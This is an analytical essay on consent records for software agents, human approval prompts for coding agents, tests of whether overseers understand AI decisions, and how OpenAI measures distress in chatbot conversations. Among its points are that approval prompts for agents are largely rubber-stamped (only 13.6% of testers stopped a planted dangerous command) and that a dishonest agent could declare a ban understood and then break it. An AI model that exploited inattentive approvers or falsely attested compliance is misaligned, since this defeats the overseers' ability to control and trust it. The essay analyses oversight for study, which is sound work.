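- *honoured*, if the receiver fulfils all the terms;
- *violated*, if someone breaks at least one of them.

Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to a real complaint against Facebook. An early version of its Tag Suggestions feature scanned photos to suggest who was in them and allegedly stored biometric data without consent, which Illinois law prohibits. In the model, background rules forbid Facebook from scanning a user's photo or storing biometric data from it. The user then agrees to let Facebook scan the photo to suggest a tag. This lifts only the ban on scanning, so storing the data is still a violation. A program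 could reach this conclusion automatically, but only because the designer had listed scanning and storing as separate actions. If the designer had treated them as one action, the user's agreement would have covered both.

The algorithm that monitors active consents could miss this violation. It checks only the terms of the consent, which in the printed example are the permission to scan and the commitment to suggest a tag. If Facebook scans a photo, suggests a tag and also stores the biometric data, it has kept to both terms, so the algorithm would label the consent "honoured". To catch the storage, the background rules would have to be checked separately, or the terms would have to include a ban on storage, which the model allows. If Facebook scans the photo but never suggests a tag, the algorithm labels the consent "violated".

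People sometimes agree outwardly to something they do not want, which Apeiron and colleagues call insincere consent. In their model, the outward act makes the consent active, and it stays active until it expires, the receiver uses it or someone openly withdraws it. This rule is sensible because people could otherwise withdraw silently and then accuse the other party of a violation. It also means that a parent who lends a child the car and then goes to sleep is still consenting.

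Apeiron and colleagues also say that the model can identify insincere consent, but none of the five items records what the giver privately wants, and none of their algorithms checks for it. If a man let his phone send his medical history to his sister to avoid an awkward moment, the model would record his consent as active and soon afterwards as honoured. The model distinguishes the receiver's real goal from its stated goal, although normally only the receiver knows whether they differ. Apeiron and colleagues have not yet tested the model with users or built it into a working system.

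### When the agent accepts the terms

Software agents now accept terms of service for people who may never see them. In the United States, a model law on electronic transactions provides that contracts made by such agents can bind their owners even if the owners are unaware of them. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes a more detailed record of what the agent agreed to. (*Anumati* is Sanskrit for consent.)

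The service publishes its policy as a list of clauses. Before using the service, the agent must submit a record of whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it. The service refuses any request under a clause the agent disputes or did not understand, but can accept others. Before each request, the agent also records which clause it considered, what it decided and why. It must consent again if the policy changes or if its own model, tools or instructions change, because a different model may interpret the same clause differently.

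Kadaboina described this procedure as a state machine for one agent and one service, and used a model checker to test nine properties. Seven of them state that something never happens:

- The agent never makes a request unless some consent record accepts the policy, at least in part.
- Neither party deletes a record.
- No decision refers to a consent record that does not exist.
- The agent never makes a request without first recording a decision to permit it.
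- Two overlapping properties require that a disputed clause never leads to permission.
- The agent makes no requests after a change to its own configuration until it consents again.

The other two properties require the agent to renew its consent eventually after a change to the policy or to itself.

All nine properties held, but the checker covered at most three policy versions, two changes to the agent and four recorded decisions per consent. Kadaboina acknowledges that this does not prove that the properties hold for larger numbers. A real agent might make thousands of decisions under one consent, and the check would not reveal a fault that first appears at the fifth decision.

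The wording of the first property is also weak. Any record in the agent's history that accepts the policy satisfies it, so an acceptance of version 1 would be enough even if the agent had rejected version 2. The last of the seven properties requires a block on requests after the agent changes, but none of the nine, as worded, requires one after the policy changes. They only require the agent to renew its consent at some point. Kadaboina's rules do block requests immediately after a policy change, so the design may well be right, but a design without that block could have passed the same check.

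A more basic problem is that the agent itself fills in the field for whether it understood a clause. A table in the paper lists understanding as "verified" under this scheme, but Kadaboina later calls the field self-attested and describes verification as an open question. An agent that marks every clause as understood gives no better evidence of understanding than a patient who ticks a box saying "I understand the risks".

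Kadaboina built a demonstration in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash marked three policy clauses as understood. The agent then refused a request to combine data for behavioural profiling, which the policy prohibited, and carried out a statistical analysis, which was allowed. The demonstration called Gemini only to read the clauses and perform the analysis, so ordinary code apparently made the refusal by comparing the declared purpose with the clause. The refusal is therefore probably not evidence that Gemini understood the clause. If the agent had labelled the profiling as statistics, the code would presumably have allowed it.

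A dishonest agent could also mark a ban as understood and then break it. Kadaboina concedes that this would create false evidence, but argues that it would make it clearer who was to blame, since the agent had acknowledged the ban. That may help in a dispute between companies, but it does not establish what the agent's owner knew, because the form has no field for the owner's understanding.

The proposal grew out of Kadaboina's experience with human users. Years earlier, Kadaboina had built a system for a consumer technology company that stored which version of the terms each person had accepted and when. The median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds, enough to read about 16 words at 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed for adults. At least half of the acceptances therefore came too quickly for anyone to have read more than a sentence or two. Kadaboina does not name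 the company or say how many people used the screen. Some of them were probably accepting small changes to terms they already knew, and the system blocked them until they accepted, which gave them a reason to hurry.

### Consent that passes through several agents

A task may pass through many agents after a person has agreed to it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop in Valencia in March 2026 where thirty experts discussed this. In one of its examples, an agent shares the user's address while booking a restaurant table. If the booking fails, the agent tries another restaurant, but the first one already has the address. If the user withdraws consent halfway through a task, agents further along may not receive the withdrawal and may carry on. Kadaboina's check cannot detect such failures, because its model contains only one agent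 and one service.

Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes a score that tells robots when to ask again. In the worked example, a patient lets a robot nurse help with "daily care". The nurse passes a task to a pharmacy robot, which passes it to a bedside robot, which is about to give the patient oral medication three hours later. The score combines four quantities between 0 and 1: how irreversible the action is (0.6), how much time has passed (0.375), how many times the task has been handed on (0.6) and how vague the original consent was (0.3). The score is their average, with irreversibility counted twice:

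$$\frac{2 \times 0.6 + 0.375 + 0.6 + 0.3}{5} = 0.495.$$

This score is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks the patient. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot would do it without asking.

Haklidir says that the weights and the threshold still need calibrating, and changing them can change the result. If vagueness counted twice instead of irreversibility, the medication would score 0.435 and the robot would not have to ask. A simpler reason to ask is that the patient never agreed to medication. Another part of the framework detects this by comparing the action with a list of authorised ones. The framework assumes that the original consent was free. It has no way to detect coercion and does not yet represent withdrawal of consent.

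### Linking an approval to an action

Other systems prompt a person for approval before the agent takes an important action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a firm which states that "a person approves every external email". To make this claim checkable, the firm has to specify the policy, the emails and period it covers, the records that would show whether the claim is true, who writes those records, and how to reach a verdict. In the paper's invented example, the policy covers emails with attachments. Before the agent sends one, a signed-in person must approve a permission that names the recipient and contains a digital fingerprint of the attachment. A separate server, which the agent does not control, issues and logs the permission.

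For one email, the logs of the agent, the permission server and the mail gateway all match, so the email complied. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server has no permission for the email. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim that every email complied. The user may have meant to approve the email, but the agent itself recorded the click, and no permission links it to this recipient and file. For a third email, the server's log was lost, so an auditor cannot tell whether it complied. To support its claim, the firm would need evidence that it had captured every email and that each one complied.

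Linking approvals to actions in this way makes them specific, much as the GDPR requires. It also prevents an agent from obtaining approval for one file and sending another. But Zhao and colleagues list what the approver understood among the things that even complete records cannot establish. The example policy lets one permission cover several documents for the same recipient, and a person who approves forty documents at once may not have opened any of them.

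### How carefully people review requests

Many coding assistants ask for approval before running a command on the user's computer, so users give a large number of approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users click without reading.

They may be, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and that users also turn down some harmless ones because they would prefer a different approach. Two very different reviewers could then have the same approval rate:

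| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices every danger | 10 of 10 | 290 of 9,990 | 97% |
| Notices no danger | 0 of 10 | 300 of 9,990 | 97% |

With harmful requests this rare, stopping all of them instead of none changes the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The useful measure is therefore the share of harmful requests that people stop.

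Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents for approval, compared with 3% of the prompts for single commands. This shows that people don't approve everything automatically. It is less clear that they read the commands carelessly, since a plan contains many choices a user might want to change, while a command to list the files in a folder contains almost none.

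An experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped the command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

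Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, and a poor human score supports that decision. The testers may also have been less careful because they were not working on their own code and may have assumed that the test environment contained nothing worth protecting, though people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The study is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a prompt, but a programmer working on a company's live database might miss such dangers at a quite different rate.

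Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may well reflect fatigue or habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. It is unclear from the article whether the timing was random. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they would account for part of the drop. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, since testers failed to stop about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

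These results show why a single figure for the measurement gap can mislead. Suppose that real users stop harmful requests as rarely as the testers did, and that they want all the harmless commands they approve. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, users would approve about nine commands they do not want. Their approvals would differ from their wishes in less than 0.1% of all requests, but in 86% of the harmful requests the prompts are meant to catch. If the rule requires users to have *considered* each command, the gap is larger, because a reflexive click on a harmless command also breaks the rule.

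Asking less often might help people pay attention. The EDPB warns of "click fatigue", in which people see so many requests for consent that they stop reading them, and says organisations have a duty to address it. Jenkins and colleagues suggest agents could ask only when they depart from what the user would expect, or require the user to log in again before a sensitive decision. They regard when to ask as an open question. Judging by the early figure in Anthropic's study, asking less often would not be enough by itself, and prompts would also need to make the danger easier to see.

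Many users have already reduced the number of prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover any Python program, which Anthropic says is practically the same as allowing everything. A log could accurately record that the user had authorised a command under such a rule, even if the user had never seen the command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

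Zhao and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be able to understand a system's limitations and to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For some of these systems, the duty applies from December 2027. A company could test its overseers as Anthropic tested its participants, by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request and recording whether they stop it. Airport security does something similar when it adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The company's test would measure how often overseers catch the kinds of danger it thought to fake, but they might still miss others, such as a routine-looking email with the wrong attachment.

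## Testing whether people understand what an AI did

An overseer who stops a fake dangerous request may not understand what the AI was doing, since she might reject a command only because it looks long and unfamiliar. A rule that requires overseers to understand a system therefore also needs a measure of understanding.

Suppose that a bank's AI rejects every applicant whose debts exceed 40% of their yearly income, and that a loan officer oversees it. The bank could test her understanding in five ways:

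- *self-rating*: ask her how well she understands the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5;
- *factual questions*: ask her which of four facts about an applicant the AI uses;
- *forward simulation*: show her new applicants and ask her to predict the AI's decisions;
- *free explanation*: ask her to explain in her own words why the AI rejected someone;
- *planted errors*: show her a case in which the AI broke its own rule, and see whether she notices.

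All five are proxies, and each can be wrong in both directions:

| Method | How someone could pass without understanding | How someone who understands could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Feels confident because the screen looks familiar | Is modest, or has high standards |
| Factual questions | Guesses, or recognises the right words in a list | Has forgotten what a term means |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the sensible decision, which the AI usually makes | Knows the rule but slips in the arithmetic |
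| Free explanation | Repeats the words on the screen | Cannot put the rule into words |
| Planted errors | Notices a figure that looks odd | Is not paying attention at that moment |

Researchers have used several of these methods on the same people, and the results often disagree.

### Predicting the next decision

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes forward simulation formally. For a case $x$, the AI makes a prediction $\hat{y}$. The user sees $x$, perhaps with an explanation, and makes an estimate $\check{y}$ of what the AI will predict. Over $n$ cases, the user's accuracy is

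$$\frac{\text{number of cases in which } \check{y} = \hat{y}}{n}.$$

The test compares a person's prediction with the AI's decision, even when that decision is wrong. If a fault makes the bank's AI reject people who owe nothing, an officer who understands the fault will predict those rejections.

In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees a case with the AI's decision and explanation, then predicts what the AI would do if the case were different. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits this distinction to Hase and Bansal. For example, the bank could ask the person whether the AI would still reject a certain man if his income doubled.

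People can predict an AI's decisions well without understanding them. If the AI approves 90% of applicants, an officer who always predicts approval will be right 90% of the time. She may also predict well by deciding each case herself, if she and the AI usually agree. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people in two phases to check whether they predict better after seeing explanations. Using language models in place of people is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the models can bypass the explanation, in which case their scores don't show whether it would help a person.

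In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which neither shortcut would work. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree and living in the UK or the US. Each participant predicted whether an AI would label each of a series of wiggly lines "Class A" or "Class B". Every line contained either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) that covered 15% of its length. The rest had random bumps of similar size, so nobody could tell by eye which bump mattered. A coloured heatmap marked the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. The two classes were equally common, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

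Instead of using a real AI, Baer and colleagues fixed every decision in advance by the peak-or-valley rule, so they knew exactly what a correct heatmap looked like. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw heatmaps in the right place, and the other three saw heatmaps shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked region was correct. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

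| Correctness of heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% heatmap correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a 15-point drop to a 2-point gain. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully further between 70% and 55%, presumably because people at 70% were already close to guessing.

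The average of 69% in the best group hides a split. Of its 51 members, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, while many of the others stayed near 10. Someone who guesses gets 16 or more right with a probability of

$$\frac{4845 + 1140 + 190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.6\%,$$

so almost all of the 23 must have learned something. But only 12 of them could name the pattern. Nine described a wrong one and two said they had found none. Baer and colleagues point out that an abstract shape is hard to put into words, so some of the eleven may have understood more than they could write. Others may have picked up a habit that worked on these lines without grasping the rule.

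The drop in accuracy does not entirely reflect a drop in understanding. The heatmaps were shifted in both practice and the test, so a participant who had worked out the rule could still fail because the heatmap pointed to the wrong bump. In the 85% group, 9 of the 17 people who named the right pattern got fewer than 16 lines right, compared with 2 of 14 in the group with correct heatmaps. Training people on shifted heatmaps and testing them on correct ones would measure what they had learned without misleading them during the test.

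### Feeling that one understands

Baer and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. Among those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed or strongly agreed that they did. So did 40% of those whose heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% of those whose heatmaps were 55% correct. In those last two groups combined, about 38 of 98 people said they understood, but none of the 98 got more than 15 of the 20 lines right. They had also just had 20 rounds of feedback, in which about half of their predictions were wrong.

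Participants also rated four other qualities of the explanations, such as how complete they seemed. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another, at .65 to .83, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average across the groups, none of them correlated with accuracy at more than .24, which accounts for only about 6% of the differences in accuracy between people. The ratings were therefore consistent with one another but were not a valid measure of accuracy.

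With fully correct heatmaps, the correlations between self-ratings and accuracy rose to between .28 and .43, mostly because of the people who predicted well. Among people who got fewer than 16 lines right, the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy. These groups are small, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, self-ratings are least useful for finding the people who need help.

Teachers show a similar mismatch. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan a self-rating scale and a multiple-choice test about AI. Correlations between parts of the scale and parts of the test ranged from .07 to .24. Unreliable tests can make a correlation look weaker than it is, but the standard correction (dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities) raises the highest figure to about .35 at most. One cluster of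 43 teachers rated themselves highly and scored low, while another cluster of 59 rated themselves low and scored near the average.

Familiarity may explain part of the mismatch. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested 70 people on a dashboard that shows whether a job-recommendation program treats groups fairly. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated at .51 with how familiar they already felt with fairness statistics, but at only .26 with their test scores.

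Self-ratings did considerably better in one recent study. Computer science students rated how well they understood code they had just produced, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in their test scores. Part of this may be due to the study's design, which compared students who had mostly written their own code with students whose code an AI had written. The first group gave higher ratings and got higher scores, which creates a correlation even if no student can tell whether they understand their code better than others in the same group do.

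### Understanding code that an agent wrote

That study is *(Im)Paired Programming*, by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026). They gave 54 students at two American colleges up to 50 minutes to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols placed per turn. Half of the students, chosen at random, had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only a few lines of generic help, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew that they would be tested afterwards.

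Every student had produced different code, so Balepur and colleagues generated each student's test from that student's own files. Each test had 12 questions, three of each of four types. Two types tested recall. In one, students picked out the names that appeared in their code from a list that included false ones. In the other, they chose which of two pieces of code was theirs when both did the same thing. The other two types tested reasoning by showing students a piece of their code and asking either what it was for or what would happen if it changed. The language model GPT-5.2 wrote the false options for the recall questions and filled in templates for the reasoning questions.

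Automatic questions could be faulty, or easier for one group than for the other. Before the study, a web developer reviewed the templates, and two students tried to answer 12 recall questions about code they had never seen. They got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not give the answers away. After the study, Balepur and colleagues checked the real questions. Depending on the type and the group, 94% to 100% of the recall questions they checked were sound. All 40 reasoning questions they sampled had the right answer marked, although in one the model had picked the wrong function to ask about.

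| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that appear in one's code | 70% | 79% |
| Recognise one's own code | 59% | 96% |
| Identify what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict the effect of a change | 74% | 75% |
| Average of the four | 67% | 84% |

The largest gap is weak evidence about understanding. Both pieces of code in those questions did the same thing, so students couldn't choose between them by knowing what the code does. They had to remember having written one of them. The agent users, who had not written theirs, did little better than guessing. The questions about what a piece of code is for are better evidence, and the agent users scored 23 points lower on those.

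The two groups did equally well on questions about the effect of a change, which are a form of counterfactual simulation. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understand how their website behaves without understanding its code. A quarter of the answers were wrong, so the questions were not trivial, but some needed only general knowledge. For example, one asked what would happen to the page if the student removed the line that centres it, which anyone who knows web design can answer from the code on the screen. With 27 people in each group, the study also can't rule out a real difference of around 15 points in either direction.

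Which row matters depends on the rule. Someone who only has to predict what a program will do needs the ability that the last type tests, but repairing the program later requires knowing what each part is for.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, and this time they all used the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. In a statistical model of the results, agent users gained about 18 points because they started from better code and lost about 20 because they understood it less. Balepur and colleagues did not assign levels of understanding at random, so these figures are suggestive at best. They do show how a performance test can miss a difference in understanding, because good code is easier to extend even for someone who does not fully understand it.

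Careful review may help people understand an agent's changes. The seven agent users who at some point accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who at some point accepted changes just by typing their next request. But the careful reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored below the average chatbot user.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an earlier experiment at Anthropic on a related question. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All 52 then took a 14-question quiz without AI. Anthropic gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, but the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about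 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

The quiz took four pilot studies to get right. In the first two, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. In the third, participants scrolled between questions and found answers to some in the code printed in others, so the final version spread the questions over several pages. Any organisation that uses an online quiz to check understanding should expect both problems.

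| | Shen and Tamkin | Balepur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 52 developers | 54 students |
| Comparison | AI assistant or no AI | Coding agent or limited chatbot |
| Subject of the questions | A library that was new to everyone | Each person's own code |
| Participants expected a test | Yes | No |
| Largest gap | Finding errors in code | Recognising one's own code |
| Smallest gap | Reading code | Predicting the effect of a change |

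Balepur and colleagues think the two studies measure different things. Shen and Tamkin tested whether people had learned something reusable, while the later study tested whether people understood one particular program. If a rule says an overseer must understand what the AI just did, the test should cover that particular work, but an overseer who will have to judge unfamiliar code in the future also needs reusable knowledge.

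AI help can increase or reduce what people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI during a study session scored higher on a later test than those who could not, and a smaller gain remained after a week. Their ratings of their own knowledge did not rise, so self-rating again failed to measure learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate performance but made them worse when they later worked alone, mainly if they had asked for solutions rather than hints. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern. The four developers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. Those groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach,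 the developers who asked more questions may have been more curious to begin with.

Test results also depend on whether people can use the AI during the test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that participants' results with AI help systematically overestimated how well they did afterwards without it.

### Building a test

Verheyden and colleagues wrote their own test for the fairness dashboard they built, because no validated test existed. Its nine questions are worth 12.5 points in total. Factual questions make up 16% of the points, predictions 36% and free explanations 48%, so that no single type decides the result. One prediction question gives a group's current scores and asks whether its overall fairness score would rise, fall or stay the same if one of those scores got worse. The main multiple-choice questions have at least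 four options plus "I don't know", to discourage guessing. The team used a pilot to help set the difficulty.

Open-ended questions need a marking scheme. Verheyden and colleagues wrote one for each, giving, for example, half a mark for mentioning that a higher score is better. Two researchers separately marked a tenth of the answers and agreed well (kappa 0.73), then one of them marked the rest. The median score was 40% before people used the dashboard for its tasks and 43% afterwards. Few people scored close to zero or full marks, so the test could distinguish between people's levels of understanding.

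Two of the questions covered the same idea in different formats. The *impact ratio* is the rate at which the program suggests jobs to one group, divided by the rate for the most privileged group. If 10% of men and 7.5% of women get a suggestion, the ratio for women is

$$\frac{7.5\%}{10\%} = 0.75.$$

In one question, participants had to choose the meaning of a ratio of 0.75 from four options. In the next, they had to explain the impact ratio in their own words while the four options were still on the screen. Before using the dashboard for the tasks, 40 of the 70 participants chose the right option. Of those 40, 16 got no marks for their explanation and only 18 got full marks.

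Guessing accounts for some of this. Twenty-six people chose one of the three wrong options. If they were all guessing, about nine others probably guessed correctly, which leaves 31 who knew the answer, or 44% of participants instead of 57%. Some of those 31 may have recognised the right wording without being able to produce it.

The multiple-choice question also failed people who could explain the idea. Of the 30 who did not choose the right option, 11 (37%) got full marks for their explanation, compared with only 45% of those who did choose it. In the free answers, participants could get full marks by writing that the ratio compares a group with the most privileged one, without showing that they knew whether 0.75 was good or bad. Someone in a hurry could also know the answer but write too little to get a mark.

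A good test should also include questions that the available information cannot answer. Otherwise it would miss people who fill in missing information without realising it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI's credit limit decisions. Participants usually read the explanations correctly, but when they needed information that an explanation did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, a user who learns that some feature counted against an applicant may conclude that raising it would help, although the explanation does not support that. In a second study with 316 people, participants recognised such unsupported conclusions more often after using a chatbot that pointed out what each explanation could not show.

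### Spoken explanations and planted errors

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had sixteen participants each use two versions of an AI agent for Excel. One made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The other paused after each important step, displayed the formula and explained what it had done. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers scored their understanding from these explanations.

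Two or more raters then divided each explanation into segments and counted those that described a step, explained why a change happened, mentioned a formula, pointed out a mistake, or named a specific column, cell or value. Explanations averaged 4.38 such segments with the step-by-step agent and 2.94 with the other. Participants completed about half of the required subtasks with either agent, so checking only their results would not have revealed any difference.

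As Sabouri and colleagues describe the count, people who say more score higher. The step-by-step agent had just shown participants its formulas and reasons, so they could score well by repeating these, much as a patient can pass teach-back by repeating the doctor's words. But a participant who said "it added up the cost of each order" might have understood the whole task and scored only one point. Raters could guard against both problems by asking a follow-up question whose answer had not been on the screen, such as what the agent would do with a blank cell.

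Tests that use planted errors seem harder to fake, because the person has to find something that is really there. Verheyden and colleagues built biases into the data behind their dashboard, such as giving women two fewer skills on average than men. They asked participants to choose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and name the group that the program treated worst. Forty-two of the 70 answered correctly, but those who did had not scored significantly better on the test of understanding. Among the measures of understanding, effort and time, only time spent on the task significantly predicted a correct answer.

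The likely reason is that the dashboard displays a fairness score for every group, so users can find the lowest one without knowing how the program calculates it. Another 14 people gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when the answer was "women". Some of them may have seen the bias and misread the question. A planted error tests understanding only if people need to understand the system to find the error. The loan officer's test would fail in the same way if the bank's software marked unusual decisions in red.

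### A specification for a population

With these results in mind, the bank could try to write a rule that someone can check. A first attempt might be "at least 80% of users from population P predict the system's action correctly on task set T". This is still ambiguous, because it could refer to the average accuracy or to the share of people who reach some standard. In the best group in Baer and colleagues' experiment, the average accuracy was 69%, but only 45% of people got at least 80% of the lines right. A more precise version would be:

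> At least 80% of loan officers who have completed the training and used version 3 of the system for a month (P) correctly predict its decision in at least 16 of 20 cases drawn at random from T, working alone and without access to the system. Half of the cases in T are approvals, and in half of them experienced officers would decide differently from the system.

The conditions on T make the two shortcuts unlikely to work. An officer who always predicts approval, or always predicts what she would decide herself, will get about 10 cases right and has less than a 1% chance of reaching 16.

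The bank can test a random sample of officers from P, but it needs a margin for sampling error. If it tests 200 officers, at least 170 (85%) must pass for it to rule out, at the usual 5% level, that the true share is below 80%. If it tests 50, at least 45 (90%) must pass.

Even then, the bank knows little about any one officer. Suppose P contains 800 experienced officers, of whom 90% would pass, and 200 new ones, of whom 40% would. In total, 800 of the 1,000 would pass, which meets the specification, but a customer whose application goes to a new officer has only a 40% chance of getting one who can predict the system.

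Testing that officer individually would help, but 20 cases is a small sample. Someone who would predict only 70% of all the cases in T correctly still has a 24% chance of getting 16 or more right. An officer can also pass with four cases wrong, and those may be the four in which the system makes its worst mistakes. The test also measures what she can do when she is trying. The testers who approved dangerous commands for Claude Code might well have predicted correctly what those commands would do if someone had asked them.

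## Detecting distress in conversations with chatbots

A chatbot that should respond differently to distressed users has to detect distress message by message. Few users fill in a questionnaire first, so developers infer distress from what people type. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published information on how it does this and how often it finds signs of distress.

### From a list of signs to a score

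OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process in which the company maps possible harms, starts to measure them, has outside experts review its definitions, changes the model and the product, and measures again. The company applied this process to three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, in which a person becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

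For each area, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a *taxonomy*, describing the properties of sensitive conversations and good and bad responses to them. In one published example, a user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model responds that it takes his fear seriously, tells him that no aircraft can do this, and suggests people he could talk to. The taxonomy brings "respond well to a user in distress" closer to a specification because it replaces "distress" with signs in the text and "well" with a description of desired behaviour.

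More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for instance by writing ideal responses and rating the model's. Language models do most of the routine grading. In an addendum to its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI describes their main measure as whether a response avoids everything that the relevant policy disallows. OpenAI also estimates from real traffic how often the signs occur:

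| Area | Users per week with signs | Messages with signs | Compliant responses, August 2025 model | Compliant responses, October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The compliance scores come from automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each area. The tests in the first row cover mental health problems more broadly. The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

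All the prevalence figures are estimates of how often *signs* appear. They don't count a suicidal person who spends the week asking ChatGPT only about spreadsheets. Later writers easily lose this distinction. Bentley and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI reported roughly 1.2 million weekly users (0.15% of 800 million) who "indicate a suicide plan or intent". They leave out OpenAI's word "potential" and its warning that the estimates may change materially.

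OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways, with quite different results. For mental health symptoms, judging by the automated scores, non-compliant responses fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The company estimates a drop of 65% in real traffic. Clinicians who rated 677 responses found 39% fewer undesired ones, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o rather than with the August version of GPT-5.

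The choice of test conversations may account for part of the gap. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it explains in its GPT-5.1 report that these are typically very long and contain undesired behaviour from past models in the earlier turns. If OpenAI chose them based on the August model's own failures, that model would score badly partly because of that choice, and almost any other model would look better. The estimate from real traffic doesn't have this problem, but it depends on finding the rare conversations that matter.

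### What the clinicians agreed about

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether a response was desirable. This range doesn't measure how often they would agree that a user was distressed, and it can't be used as an accuracy rate for detecting distress.

The clinicians' 71% to 77% agreement about responses is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the responses they considered desirable. If two raters each call half of the responses desirable, that agreement corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.42 to 0.54. If each calls 80% desirable, kappa falls to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but does not publish the share.

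In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight factors. Inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the topics where consensus is most important. Interviews suggested that they disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, which prioritized immediate safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural context, and not because they were careless. The average of their ratings might therefore describe a response that none of them would recommend.

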